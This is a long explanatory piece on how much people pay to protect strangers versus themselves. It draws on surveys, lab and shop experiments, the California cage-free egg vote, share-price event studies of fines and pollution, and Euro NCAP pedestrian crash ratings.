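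People who give these answers may still care about pedestrians. Someone who values a stranger's life at 9% of their own, in line with the Zurich estimate, would value ten strangers at 90% of their own life. They would still prefer the car that protects its passengers, and more strongly if a relative were in it. The same person might happily pay for a softer hood to protect pedestrians.

The surveys may also exaggerate how much the programming would affect sales. Participants pictured the fatal crash as certain, but hardly any real car would ever face this choice. Suppose the chance were one in a million over the life of the car. A selfish driver who valued survival at $10 million would want a discount of only $10 to accept the self-sacrificing version. The surveys asked people how likely they were to buy a car without giving a price or a probability, so we can't tell whether they would accept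 the car for $10 less.

Other evidence suggests that people can be less selfish about such crashes. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, a study by Frank and colleagues, most participants favored sacrificing the passenger even when they took the passenger's point of view. But they were judging what should happen in a crash, not choosing a car for their family.

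*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes the findings on self-driving cars as a disconnect between what people want as citizens and what they want as consumers. The disconnect resembles the vote-buy gap for eggs, except that people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys did not want a law either. Even when the car would save ten lives, average support for enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

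Free riding alone does not explain this opposition. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a rule that kills one person to save ten should make the average person safer. People who refuse to buy the self-sacrificing car should still want everyone to have it, as in the egg model. Perhaps opponents thought of themselves only as passengers, or objected to the government deciding that their car should kill them. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could increase deaths overall, by putting people off self-driving cars that would prevent most other crashes.

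### What Swedes would pay for road safety

Surveys can also ask people directly how much they would pay to protect somebody else. In *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, Andersson and Lindberg (2009) analyzed a 1998 survey in the Swedish city of Örebro, which 1,040 of the 1,950 people contacted completed. The questionnaires described an imaginary device that would remove all risk of death or severe injury in city traffic for whoever used it. They asked each person whether they would pay a given yearly rent, which was between about $25 and $2,500 in most versions. Depending on the group, the device was for the person answering, a child, their household, or a relative or friend. A fifth group considered a tax-funded program that would remove the risk for the whole city.

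| Who gets the protection | Average yearly payment | Compared with a device for oneself |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | $395–$589 | 1 |
| One of the respondent's children | $768–$1,955 | 1.9–3.3 |
| The whole household | $674–$1,055 | 1.7–1.8 |
| A relative or friend | $130–$312 | 0.33–0.53 |
| Everyone in the city | $131–$337 | 0.33–0.57 |

The ranges come from different statistical methods and, for relatives and friends, from two groups of respondents. People valued their child's safety more than their own, and a relative's or friend's at a third to a half of their own. The survey didn't ask about a device for a stranger, but people would presumably value a stranger's safety even less, so the results are compatible with the 9% from Zurich.

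The amount people offered for the citywide program makes little sense if they were valuing only safety. The program would protect the respondent just as well as a personal device, and would also protect about 120,000 other people. Even a selfish person should pay as much for it as for the device, yet people offered about half as much or less. They also offered no more to protect the whole household than to protect one child, although these answers came from different groups, with mothers asked about children and a mixed group asked about households. Amounts that don't grow with the number of people protected suggest that respondents were partly paying for a warm glow.

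Andersson and Lindberg offer several other explanations for the low value of the public program. People may expect the government to run it badly, or refuse to contribute if they think others won't. They may dislike making their neighbors pay a tax, which would also be a kind of generosity. Or they may not believe that a "device" and a "program" would work equally well.

A later Swedish survey tested that last explanation with a single product. *Willingness to pay for private and public traffic safety improvements* reports what 1,022 people were willing to pay for a phone app that would warn drivers about nearby cyclists and pedestrians and halve the risk of a serious accident. In one version, people bought the app for themselves. In another, taxpayers funded it, a government agency developed it, and anyone could download it. The amounts people would pay for these two versions did not differ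 significantly.

Respondents who cared about other people's safety could still have stated equal amounts. They might value the protection that the public app gave others but regret the tax it imposed on them, and the two could cancel out. A purely selfish respondent would give the same answer. The survey resolves a puzzle from the earlier research, but it does not measure how much Swedes value a stranger's safety.

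When a private company developed the tax-funded app instead of the government agency, the app protected the same people, but respondents offered less for it and half offered nothing. Some of the difference in earlier surveys between "private" and "public" safety may therefore have reflected people's opinions of the supplier or the product rather than how much they cared about the beneficiaries.

*The value of safety or the value of the good?*, a 2024 follow-up by Andersson Järnberg, Andrén and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It surveyed 2,667 Swedes about several products. People would pay an average of 10.77 kronor a month (about a euro) for the public app and 7.86 for the private one to halve the risk of an accident. But they would pay more for better lights of their own (18.82 kronor) than for better lights along public paths (12.92). They also preferred having their own studded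 tires or shoes to public treatment of icy paths. The stated reduction in risk was the same each time, so respondents must have had views about the products themselves, and many were skeptical of the app.

### When the buyer suffers the loss

People pay far more readily to protect themselves. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, ran an online experiment in which 610 people shopped on a simulated website. An ordinary basket of products earned them 20 coins, and a basket personalized by an AI system earned them 35, with 50 coins worth $1. To use the AI system, they had to share personal data. In some groups, the data had a 30% chance of leaking to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them 30 coins more, for an expected loss of 9 coins. Other groups knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%.

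Before playing a second round, participants could bid between 0 and 30 coins for a privacy label that would protect them from leaks. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. Bidding less than the label was worth could therefore only make people miss a good deal.

The label was worth 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets, to people who had avoided the AI system because of the risk. To people who had used it anyway, the label was worth their expected loss plus whatever they would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of a leak, but never more than 15 coins in total. Non-users bid 13.6 coins on average, close to the theoretical value, and users bid 17.7. Users who knew that the risk was 30% bid 17.3 on average, nearly twice their expected loss.

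The average bid was close to 15, but this is weak evidence that people bid carefully, because 15 was also the midpoint of the range and careless bids would have averaged about the same. At least some participants were not careless, since those who shared the data and then learned that it had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins. A comparison group faced an equally large random surcharge instead of a leak, and their original bids were about the same, so people seem to have been paying mostly for protection against losing money.

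AI users bear the risk of data leakage themselves, at least in part, and they paid more than the full expected cost to avoid it. Buyers in the Zurich experiment paid about a tenth of the cost to a bystander. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the ratio between these figures to mean much. A cleaner test would offer everyone the same label and vary only whether a leak cost the buyer or a stranger 30 coins. If the earlier reasoning is right, the average bid would be much lower when the label protects a stranger, but still well above zero.

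### From the laboratory to the shop

Experimental markets can rule out explanations that ordinary sales figures leave open. Bartling and colleagues note that people who buy fair-trade coffee may think it tastes better. The products in their Zurich experiment differed only in price and in harm to bystanders, so it shows that some buyers will pay to spare an outsider even when they gain nothing else. The experiment is a much less reliable guide to how much they would pay in a shop.

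In the Zurich experiment, the victim was another participant and the loss was certain. In the basic market, buyers could see when choosing which products would cause it. By contrast, a person who buys a pickup may never hit anyone, and a customer choosing an AI service doesn't know whom it might harm. Buying a product worth 50 points in the experiment also took 60 points from someone else. Few everyday purchases do so much harm relative to their value, and smaller harms are easier to overlook.

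Sparing others also cost buyers little. A premium of 4.8 points was worth about $1.20, and because only one round in 24 counted, the expected cost was about five cents per purchase. The researchers had supplied the money, and participants knew that their choices were being recorded. Some people may have behaved better than they do when nobody is studying them, or spent the researchers' money more freely than their own.

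Other features of the laboratory could make people less generous than they are in shops. Sellers were anonymous, so they couldn't win loyal customers by building a reputation for responsibility. Buyers couldn't impress their friends with a harmless purchase, as the owner of an electric car can. These effects may partly offset the others, but the experiment with paid information suggests that people are still less generous in shops overall. Concern for bystanders fell by more than half when learning the facts cost 25 cents, and finding out whom a product hurts is usually harder for real shoppers.

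## What people buy in shops and what they vote for

The generosity people show in experiments reflects more than a wish to look good to researchers. Engelmann, Friedrichsen and Kübler (2018) found in *Fairness in Markets and Market Experiments* that people who would pay more in a laboratory market so that a worker earned a higher wage were also more likely to choose a fair-trade product. Experiments in real shops show how much of that generosity carries over to shopping.

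### Ethical labels on coffee, clothes and plywood

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested whether an ethical label increases coffee sales in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Fair Trade certification promises farmers in poor countries a minimum price, and the chain already sold two popular Fair Trade coffees from bulk bins. In 2008 and 2009, the researchers compared sales under a Fair Trade label with sales under a generic label with no ethical message, because any new label can attract shoppers' attention. With prices unchanged, the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10%.

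Sales of the more expensive of the two coffees held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%, as shoppers switched to cheap coffees without the label. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, over 75% of American coffee buyers had said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade, about 16% of the average price at the time.

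The steady sales of the expensive coffee are encouraging for ethical companies, but they don't show how much buyers valued the label. Regular buyers may have liked the taste enough to accept the same price increase without the label. If they were paying for the label, some probably paid a larger premium than the farmers received. Fair Trade farmers received 20 cents a pound above the market price, and an 8% increase on any coffee that costs more than $2.50 a pound is more than 20 cents.

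*Ethical differentiation and market behavior* (Rode, Hogarth and Le Menestrel, 2006) describes a laboratory market in which one of three sellers had an extra cost of 5 units per sale, which went to a charity fighting child labor. That seller made 26% of all sales, and its customers paid on average almost 8 units more than customers of the other two. They could have helped the charity more by buying the cheaper product and donating the difference. People who shop this way seem to be paying for the warm glow of giving rather than for how much good their money does.

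Extra information may add little once shoppers know which product is ethical. In *Do Information, Price, or Morals Influence Ethical Consumption?*, Andorfer and Liebe (2014) tested whether information, a moral appeal or a 20% price cut would increase sales of Fair Trade coffee in three German supermarkets. Only the price cut had a statistically significant effect. With so few stores, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the 10% found in America. The two results are compatible in any case, because the American label let shoppers identify the Fair Trade coffee, while the German treatments were meant to make them care more about coffee they could presumably already recognize.

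Germans are much more generous in surveys. In *Information Source and Content* (von Grafenstein, Iweala and Ruml, 2021), 2,500 Germans said they would pay an average of 47 to 56 cents more for a 100-gram chocolate bar with a Fairtrade label. Reading a supportive leaflet about Fairtrade did not raise that amount. Fairtrade products make up only 1.7% of the total market in Switzerland and 1.5% in Sweden, which are among the highest shares anywhere. These shares understate demand somewhat because many goods have no Fairtrade version, but they are still hard to reconcile with people being willing to pay half a euro more for a chocolate bar.

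Researchers have also tried ethical labels on other goods. The table combines an experiment from Hainmueller and Hiscox's *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* (2015) with earlier ones that they and Rode and colleagues summarize. The labels described good working conditions, except for the plywood label, which was environmental.

| Product and place | Price of the labeled product | Result |
|---|---|---|
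| Women's linen suit ($130), 111 US outlet stores | Unchanged | Sales rose 14% |
| Yoga pants ($18) and men's T-shirts ($12), same stores | Unchanged | No detectable effect |
| Plywood, two stores in Oregon | 2% above the unlabeled version | 37% of buyers' purchases were labeled |
| Socks, a department store in Michigan | Same as the unlabeled version | 43% of customers chose the label |
| Socks, same store | 40% above the unlabeled version | Nearly 25% of sales were labeled |
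| Towels and candles, a store in New York | 10–20% above the earlier price | Sales rose |

The sock experiment is not strong evidence that a quarter of shoppers will pay a great deal for better working conditions. When both kinds of socks cost the same, only 43% of people chose the ones with the label, but more than half should have if the label attracted them. In interviews, more than half of the customers had either not noticed the label or not understood it. Some of those who paid 40% extra may have grabbed a pair without comparing prices.

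Sales of the towels and candles rose when the label appeared and, oddly, rose again when the price went up. Shoppers may have taken the higher price as a sign of quality, or found the ethical claim easier to believe when the product cost more. Either way, we can't attribute the whole premium to concern for factory workers.

The suits are clearer evidence of a preference, because Hainmueller and Hiscox randomly assigned the signs to stores. But the ethical suit cost no more than before, and a company that spends money on safety needs customers to pay more. The plywood sales show that customers may refuse even a small premium. When the labeled plywood cost 2% more, most purchases were of the unlabeled version.

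### Why some people act on their principles

Berberyan, Jastram and colleagues (2025), in *Attitude Without Action*, compared people who buy ethical clothes with people who care about the same issues but don't buy such clothes. In a 2019 survey, 1,000 Germans saw ten sets of four features and picked the most and least important in each. The features included ethical ones, such as safe working conditions and no child labor, and ordinary ones, such as low prices and fashionable design. Respondents could not call everything important, which made it hard to give flattering answers.

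In all, 728 people picked ethical features as most important more often than as least important. Of these, 299 said they had bought clothes from ethical brands. The other 429, about 59%, said they had not, which showed a gap between their ethical attitudes and their behavior (an attitude-behavior gap).

People who bought ethical clothes and people who didn't were about equally likely to find them expensive, inconvenient, hard to find, poor in quality or hard to learn about. The non-buyers saw less personal benefit in buying them and felt less social pressure to do so. Their principles were only slightly weaker, averaging 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for the buyers.

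This fits the idea that even people who care about others buy more readily when they get something for themselves. But people who have already bought ethical clothes may find personal benefits in them afterward, to justify what they spent. The purchases were also self-reported, and a single ethical T-shirt could be enough to classify someone as having no gap.

Price probably matters more than the comparison suggests. Richer respondents were more likely to act on their principles, and people who agree that a shirt is expensive may still differ in whether they can afford it.

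### California's eggs

Voting gives people another way to act on their principles, and they sometimes vote to regulate products they buy themselves. In 1976, Michigan voters approved refundable deposits on beer and soft-drink containers by 64% to 36%. At the time, less than 15% of the beer containers and less than 25% of the soft-drink containers people bought were returnable, according to research that Vukina and colleagues cite.

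California's vote on caged hens is the best-documented case. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, reports that 63% of voters approved the ban, Proposition 12, in November 2018. Vukina and colleagues give 61%, which matches the average across precincts in Woolley's data when precincts of all sizes count equally.

Estimates of what Californians were buying differ more. Vukina and colleagues found that 14% to 15% of eggs were cage-free, while Woolley found 25%, plus 5% with other higher-welfare labels. Both used supermarket scanner data from the same company but selected and averaged stores and products differently. The vote-buy gap was therefore between 33 and 47 percentage points.

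Woolley uses the gap to estimate how much Californians value the ban. Since the ban covers everybody's eggs, the value people place on other people's eggs being cage-free is what they would pay for the ban minus what they would pay for cage-free eggs of their own. Woolley calls this non-use value because it doesn't depend on eating the eggs.

Scanner data show that shoppers in the median ZIP code would pay only 11 cents more per dozen for their own eggs to be cage-free. That amount covers every reason they might have, including taste and a clear conscience. Cage-free eggs cost $1.06 more, so most people didn't buy them.

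The ban would leave a person who bought caged eggs 95 cents worse off per dozen, because they would pay $1.06 more for eggs worth 11 cents more to them. The average American eats about 25 dozen eggs a year and would eat about 24 at the higher price. At these averages, the yearly loss is about $23. Woolley calculates the loss separately for each of 19,061 precincts, using local prices.

If voters care about their grocery bills, precincts where the ban would cost more should support it less. At first, Woolley found no such pattern, probably because many residents of some neighborhoods like premium food. Shops there may charge more for cage-free eggs, and the same residents also like the ban.

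Woolley separated the two effects by using the fact that some supermarket chains stock more cage-free eggs than others across all their stores. A chain's stocking habits elsewhere affect prices in a neighborhood but don't reflect that neighborhood's tastes. Using only the price differences that came from these habits, Woolley found that each extra dollar of yearly cost reduced support among buyers of caged eggs by about 1.6 percentage points.

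Woolley assumes that the 30% of voters who already bought cage-free or better eggs all voted for the ban. On that assumption, about 47% of the other voters must have supported it to bring the total to 63%. If the ban costs these caged-egg buyers $23 a year, and each extra dollar lowers their support by 1.6 percentage points, half of them would support it at a cost of about $21. The median caged-egg buyer would therefore value the ban's effect on other people's eggs at roughly $21 a year.

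Woolley's full model, which allows for differences between precincts, gives $17. Adding $2.60, the private value of about 24 dozen cage-free eggs, brings the total to about $20 per person per year. More than 85% of what voters would pay for the ban is therefore for benefits that don't show up in their purchases.

### How much of the harm the shopper counts

Woolley's figures can be roughly compared with the Zurich experiment, in which buyers gave up $9 to spare a bystander $100. If 70% of a person's 25 dozen eggs a year come from caged hens, $17 per person works out to about 97 cents for each of those 17.5 dozen. Getting one dozen eggs out of cages is therefore worth about 97 cents to Californians as a whole, and a typical shopper would pay 11 cents to do it, or about 11% of that.

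The two percentages are close partly by luck. The 11 cents includes whatever shoppers would pay for taste or health, so the part that reflects concern for hens or for other Californians must be smaller. The 97 cents counts the hens' suffering only as far as people mind it. Counting it in full could make the shopper's share of the harm much lower still.

### What voters expected to pay

The $17 estimate depends heavily on what voters thought the ban would cost them. Buyers of caged eggs split almost evenly in the vote, so the median buyer must have valued the ban at close to its expected cost. If all voters had expected half the price increase that Woolley assumes, the estimate would be about half as large.

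Voters could have read different forecasts of how much the ban would raise egg prices. The official guide the state sent every registered voter warned that consumer prices were likely to rise, and Woolley takes from it a figure of 30%, or about $1.06 a dozen. The *Los Angeles Times* reported an egg-industry estimate of only one or two cents per egg, or about $3 to $6 a year for someone who eats 24 dozen. If voters relied on that estimate, the value of the ban implied by their votes would be correspondingly lower.

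Complete ignorance of the cost is a less plausible explanation for the vote. In 2008, about 64% of California voters had approved a law against cramped cages, which took effect in 2015. Research that Vukina and colleagues cite found that egg prices from 2014 to 2016 were about 22% higher than they would have been without it. Voters then approved a stricter law by almost the same margin. They had had a chance to notice the higher prices, though some may not have connected them with the first law.

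Proposition 12 also set space requirements for calves and breeding pigs. Some of the $17 may therefore be for pigs and calves, and Woolley's calculation leaves out any increase in bacon prices that voters expected to pay.

Woolley checks the model by comparing its prediction that 64% of Californians would gain from the ban with the 63% who voted for it. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Woolley fitted the model to precinct votes that add up to nearly the same total.

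### Voting to feel good

People may also vote for a ban because voting for it feels good, whatever happens to the hens. Economists call this expressive voting. If a ban would cost a voter $23 and their chance of casting the deciding vote were one in a million, the expected cost of voting for it would be about two-thousandths of a cent. The voter gets the satisfaction of voting for kindness whether or not their vote decides anything, so even a penny's worth of satisfaction would outweigh that expected cost.

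Woolley accepts that the $17 is an upper limit if voters get satisfaction from expressing themselves. But voters who cared only about self-expression would ignore local egg prices, and Woolley found that higher costs reduced support. This is good evidence that the vote was not entirely expressive, provided that the chains' stocking habits are unrelated to local tastes. When the estimate did not rely on those habits, the cost had no detectable effect.

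### An experiment with cookies

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) re-created the gap with real food and money. Participants could buy a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from what was left.

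In the basic version, about 80% of people who had chosen a snack made with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks. So the gap can't arise only because voters and egg buyers are different people. Vegans, for instance, might vote for a ban without ever buying an egg.

The researchers also tested whether people vote for a ban because they mistakenly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and so expect the ban to cost them nothing. They found some support for this explanation when they gave people clear information about the eggs in each cookie. But even then, as Lusk writes in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the market share of cage-free snacks.

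The gap between how participants voted and what they bought was larger in voting groups of about 5 than in groups of about 50. Two explanations predict the opposite. Vukina and colleagues argue that people vote for a ban because it changes everybody's purchases, which should widen the gap in big groups, where a ban affects more cookies. Expressive voting should also widen it there, since one vote is less likely to decide the result. A thesis on the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, concluded that the data did not strongly support any of the explanations it tested.

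This counts against Vukina and colleagues' explanation, though not decisively. With the same mix of people as in the invented town from earlier, their model predicts support of about 50% in a group of 5 and 59% in a group of 50. An experiment could easily miss a 9-point difference. The opposite result is harder to reconcile with the model, but a ban on a few dozen cookies spares hardly any hens whatever the group size, and participants may have voted on the principle without considering group size.

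Lusk's remaining explanation is that people may simply have different preferences in the two roles, more public-spirited when they vote and more selfish when they shop. The participants' later choices fit this. After a ban, between 22% and 43% of those who had bought cookies bought none, because only the more expensive ones remained. Some may have been willing to give up cookies for the hens' sake, but others had probably voted for a ban that left only cookies they were unwilling to pay for.

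Vukina and colleagues support their explanation with data from 18,837 California precincts. As their model predicts, the vote-buy gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones, and narrower where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. They used membership in those parties as a sign that fewer people cared about hens. A typical difference in party membership between precincts went with a difference of about 11 percentage points in the gap, compared with about 1 point for a typical difference in price.

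These patterns would appear under nearly any explanation. Fewer people buy cage-free eggs where they cost more, whether those who don't buy them are free riders, selfish or confused about labels, and fewer people support the ban where more voters are conservative. The precinct data also can't be used to test the effect of group size, because everyone was voting on the same statewide law. The cookie experiment, though small, was therefore a harder test of the theory than the precinct data. Woolley's estimate doesn't settle the dispute either, because it measures how far votes and purchases diverge, and Woolley leaves open whether the cause is altruism, warm glow or something else.

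Whether safety ratings can change what people buy depends on why shoppers won't pay for safety they would vote for. If they refuse because one purchase achieves so little, a better label won't change their minds. If they are public-spirited as voters but selfish as shoppers, a label that reminds them of the victims might.

### Organic eggs and cage-free eggs

Experiments predict shop prices well for some ethical-sounding products and badly for others. Vukina and colleagues report that Lai and Yue (2020) compared the premiums people paid or promised in experiments with premiums estimated from store scanner data. The two agreed for organic eggs, but store premiums were significantly smaller for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs.

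Buyers' belief in a health benefit could explain the difference. Many people buy organic food because they think it is better for them, and they have no reason to exaggerate that motive to a researcher or ignore it in a shop. Cage-free eggs mainly benefit hens, so participants who want to look kind may pay extra for them in an experiment and then buy ordinary eggs when nobody is watching.

The difference is also large in Woolley's scanner data. The estimates imply that shoppers would pay about $1.10 extra per dozen for organic eggs, roughly ten times the premium for cage-free ones. But they also imply that shoppers would pay about $1.34 more per dozen for pasture-raised eggs than for caged ones, and "pasture-raised" describes how the hens live. These shoppers may care a great deal about hens, or they may expect these eggs to taste better and contain more nutrients. Concern for hens may also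 explain part of the organic premium, since people may associate organic eggs with happier hens.

Surveys from Sweden don't resolve this. Carlsson and colleagues, whom Vukina and colleagues cite, found that people were about as willing to avoid genetically modified food themselves as to have it banned, as we would expect if they feared for their own health. But another survey by the same researchers also found no significant difference between people's willingness to avoid eggs from caged hens and their willingness to have them banned. The choices were hypothetical, so respondents could say they would buy cage-free eggs without having to pay for them.

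A shop could test the health explanation by telling a random half of its customers that organic and cage-free eggs are no more nutritious than ordinary ones. If organic buyers are mainly protecting themselves, the organic premium should fall sharply, while the 11-cent premium for cage-free eggs should barely change.

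## How markets treat companies and cars that harm outsiders

Shoppers who won't pay extra for an ethical product may still leave a company after a scandal. Investors lose money when that happens, so a fall in the company's share price partly reflects how many customers they expect to leave. Economists have used share prices to compare companies that cheated their own customers with companies that hurt outsiders.

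### Measuring a lost reputation

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons, so researchers first work out what the price would probably have done without the news. They look at how the company's shares moved with the stock market over an earlier period, often about a year of trading, and fit the formula

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return.

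Here *β* measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and *α* is their average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Researchers add up the abnormal returns for the few days around the announcement.

Part of any fall is money that the company will have to hand over. The rest is the reputational loss:

reputational loss = abnormal fall in market value − fine − compensation.

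It represents the profits that investors expect the company to lose because customers, lenders and suppliers will trust it less.

Suppose a regulator punishes a bank worth £10 billion, whose shares have a *β* of 1.2 and an *α* of about zero. Over the three days around the announcement, the market rises by 0.5%, so the bank's shares should rise by 0.6%. They fall by 1.9% instead. The abnormal return is −2.5%, or a loss of £250 million. If the bank has to pay a fine of £15 million and compensation of £25 million, its reputational loss is £210 million, or 2.1% of its value.

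This works best when all the news arrives at once. In the United States, a case often starts with rumors and an investigation, and the verdict, the fine and private lawsuits may follow over several years. Each step moves the share price a little, and other news affects the price over the same period.

### Fines in London

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used British financial regulators' announcements to measure reputational damage more cleanly than American data allow. The regulators used to disclose most cases only after finishing them, and then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Investors in Britain hardly ever sued over such cases, so shareholders didn't have to guess at further costs.

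The study started with all 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. It excluded 28 cases in which the news had leaked early, 7 in which the regulator had not stated the amount of compensation, and 8 in which a change of ownership or other company news could have affected the share price, leaving 40 cases.

In 26 of these cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, most often by selling people unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to guard against money laundering or by trading in a way that moved another company's share price. The table shows the averages as percentages of the companies' market value.

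| Who was harmed | Abnormal return | Fine | Compensation | Change in value beyond fine and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |
| Outsiders (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | +0.43% |

Armour and colleagues estimate that the average reputational loss was nearly nine times the fines, and about five times the fines and compensation together. Companies that had harmed outsiders paid larger fines relative to their size but suffered no measurable reputational loss. The small gains in the last row are not statistically different from zero.

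A bank that has to stop selling bad mortgages loses the income from them as well as its reputation, so some of the apparent reputational loss could be lost income. Armour and colleagues checked this by separating out misconduct that had clearly made money. Among companies that had harmed customers or investors, those whose misconduct was profitable lost no more than the others.

Factors other than who was hurt explain some of the difference between the two groups. When Armour and colleagues allowed for company size, penalty size, industry and whether the case came after the financial crisis began in 2007, the gap shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained statistically significant.

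Fourteen cases are also too few, and vary too much, to rule out a moderate reputational loss of nearly 2%. Half of them involved failures to report transactions properly, for which HSBC, for example, paid £100,000 in 2005. Even a conscientious customer might not close an account over faulty reporting, so these cases are a poor guide to how customers would react if their bank had helped to ruin strangers.

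The losses in the other group don't all reflect customers' anger either. Six of the 26 companies had disclosed important news too late, which hurts shareholders. Investors may have sold those shares because they no longer trusted the managers.

### Polluters and their customers

Pollution is a better test because it can seriously harm outsiders. In 1986, for example, a storage tank owned by the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) explain why customers might not punish a company for this kind of harm.

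Customers who learn that a company defrauds people have a selfish reason to leave, since they could be its next victims. But if an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer and poisons the fish downstream, the fishermen can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere, because they never bought anything from it. Its customers could, but they have no selfish reason to, because the dumping doesn't make their metal parts any worse.

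Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect polluters to lose business. Customers might organize a boycott, or suspect that a company that falsifies its environmental records also cuts corners on its products. Employees and suppliers might ask for more money to work with a polluter. A waste company with a bad record might struggle to find a town willing to accept its next incinerator.

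In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the research, reports on a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when it reported formal charges. Among the violations with penalty data, the fines, damages and cleanup costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, while the fall in share value averaged only 0.62%.

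Companies lost less value than they had to pay. One likely reason is that the newspaper first reported some cases when the company settled, and investors may already have expected the payment by then. Without those cases, about a fifth of the fall in value was left over as a possible reputational loss, too little to distinguish from zero. By contrast, earlier research on companies that had defrauded the people they did business with attributed over 90% of the total cost to lost reputation.

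The pattern across companies also suggests that investors worried more about legal penalties than about losing customers. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damages were larger, but the type of harm made no difference. If customers had been leaving because of the pollution, share prices should have fallen more for a poisoned river than for a minor breach with the same fine.

The original data predate social media and the spread of ethical investing, either of which might have made pollution more damaging to a company's reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the old results and repeated the analysis with newer cases. In the newer cases, share prices fell less, and the average reputational loss was again insignificant. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value,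 which may be why investors reacted less.

The original sample came only from *The Wall Street Journal*, which was more likely to report big scandals than obscure ones. This probably strengthens the conclusion, since the scandals that make the news should do the most damage to reputations.

Still, share prices reflect what customers do only indirectly. If one customer in 200 left a polluter for good, its value might fall by around half a percent, which is too small for studies of this size to detect reliably. Investors and customers may also have known about the pollution for years and learned little from a new fine. And a study of misconduct measures what bad companies lose, which may differ from what careful companies can charge.

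The results may not carry over to software, either. If an AI model helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers, other customers might conclude that the developer was careless with security in general and move their data elsewhere. The developer would then lose business over a harm to outsiders, even if none of those customers cared about the hospital.

### Separate stars for passengers and pedestrians

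Crash ratings show how companies respond when one published score covers the buyer's safety and another covers everyone else's. Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests use dummy heads and legs to measure how a car's front would injure a pedestrian. A car could earn up to 36 points, including 24 for protecting the head. Until 2008, Euro NCAP converted these points into a separate rating of up to four stars.

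In 1997, Euro NCAP's first year, 30% of the cars it tested got one star for pedestrian protection and 70% got two. Strandroth, Rizzi and colleagues, in *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP*, suspect that these scores reflected coincidence more than engineering. Ten years later, 13% of cars got one star, 65% got two and 19% got three.

Protection for adults inside the car improved much faster over the same period. Five stars for adult occupants seemed out of reach when the program began, according to the Euro NCAP statement carried by The Auto Channel, but they were common by 2008. That year, the Mercedes-Benz ML, a large off-road vehicle, earned five stars for protecting adult occupants and one for protecting pedestrians.

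Carmakers evidently believed that the occupant rating sold cars, since they spent money on earning its stars. At Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary, Fiat's chief executive credited the programme with changing what consumers bought, though he may have been flattering his hosts. The European Commission quotes his remarks on its road-safety website.

The neglected pedestrian score was related to how badly pedestrians were hurt in real crashes. Strandroth and colleagues compared it with the injuries of 488 pedestrians hit by cars in Sweden between 2003 and 2010, on roads with speed limits of up to 50 kilometers an hour. Pedestrians hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower risk of death or permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars, and a 38% lower risk of death or an impairment roughly as serious as losing a foot, or worse.

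The stars made no significant difference on faster roads. An earlier analysis of police reports from Britain, France and Germany had found no relationship between the stars and injuries, but the Swedish researchers had hospital records, which describe injuries in much more detail.

Euro NCAP combined its ratings in 2009. In *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, written before the change, its secretary general, van Ratingen (2008), explained that success in protecting adults was hiding from consumers that pedestrian protection was improving more slowly. So many cars did well on the adult rating that it no longer helped people choose between them, and a single rating would also be simpler to understand.

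The new rating was a weighted average of scores for protecting adult occupants (50%), children (20%) and pedestrians (20%), and for safety equipment such as electronic stability control (10%). Cars also had to reach a minimum score in each area, and Euro NCAP raised these minimums in steps to give manufacturers time to adapt.

| Rules for five stars | Minimum overall score | Minimum pedestrian score |
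|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70% | 25% |
| 2010 | 75% | 40% |
| 2012 | 80% | 60% |

The minimum score for pedestrian protection mattered more than the area's weight in the average. Under the 2012 rules, a car with perfect scores in the other three areas and zero for pedestrians would have had an overall score of exactly 80%. That would have been enough for five stars without the separate 60% minimum for pedestrian protection.

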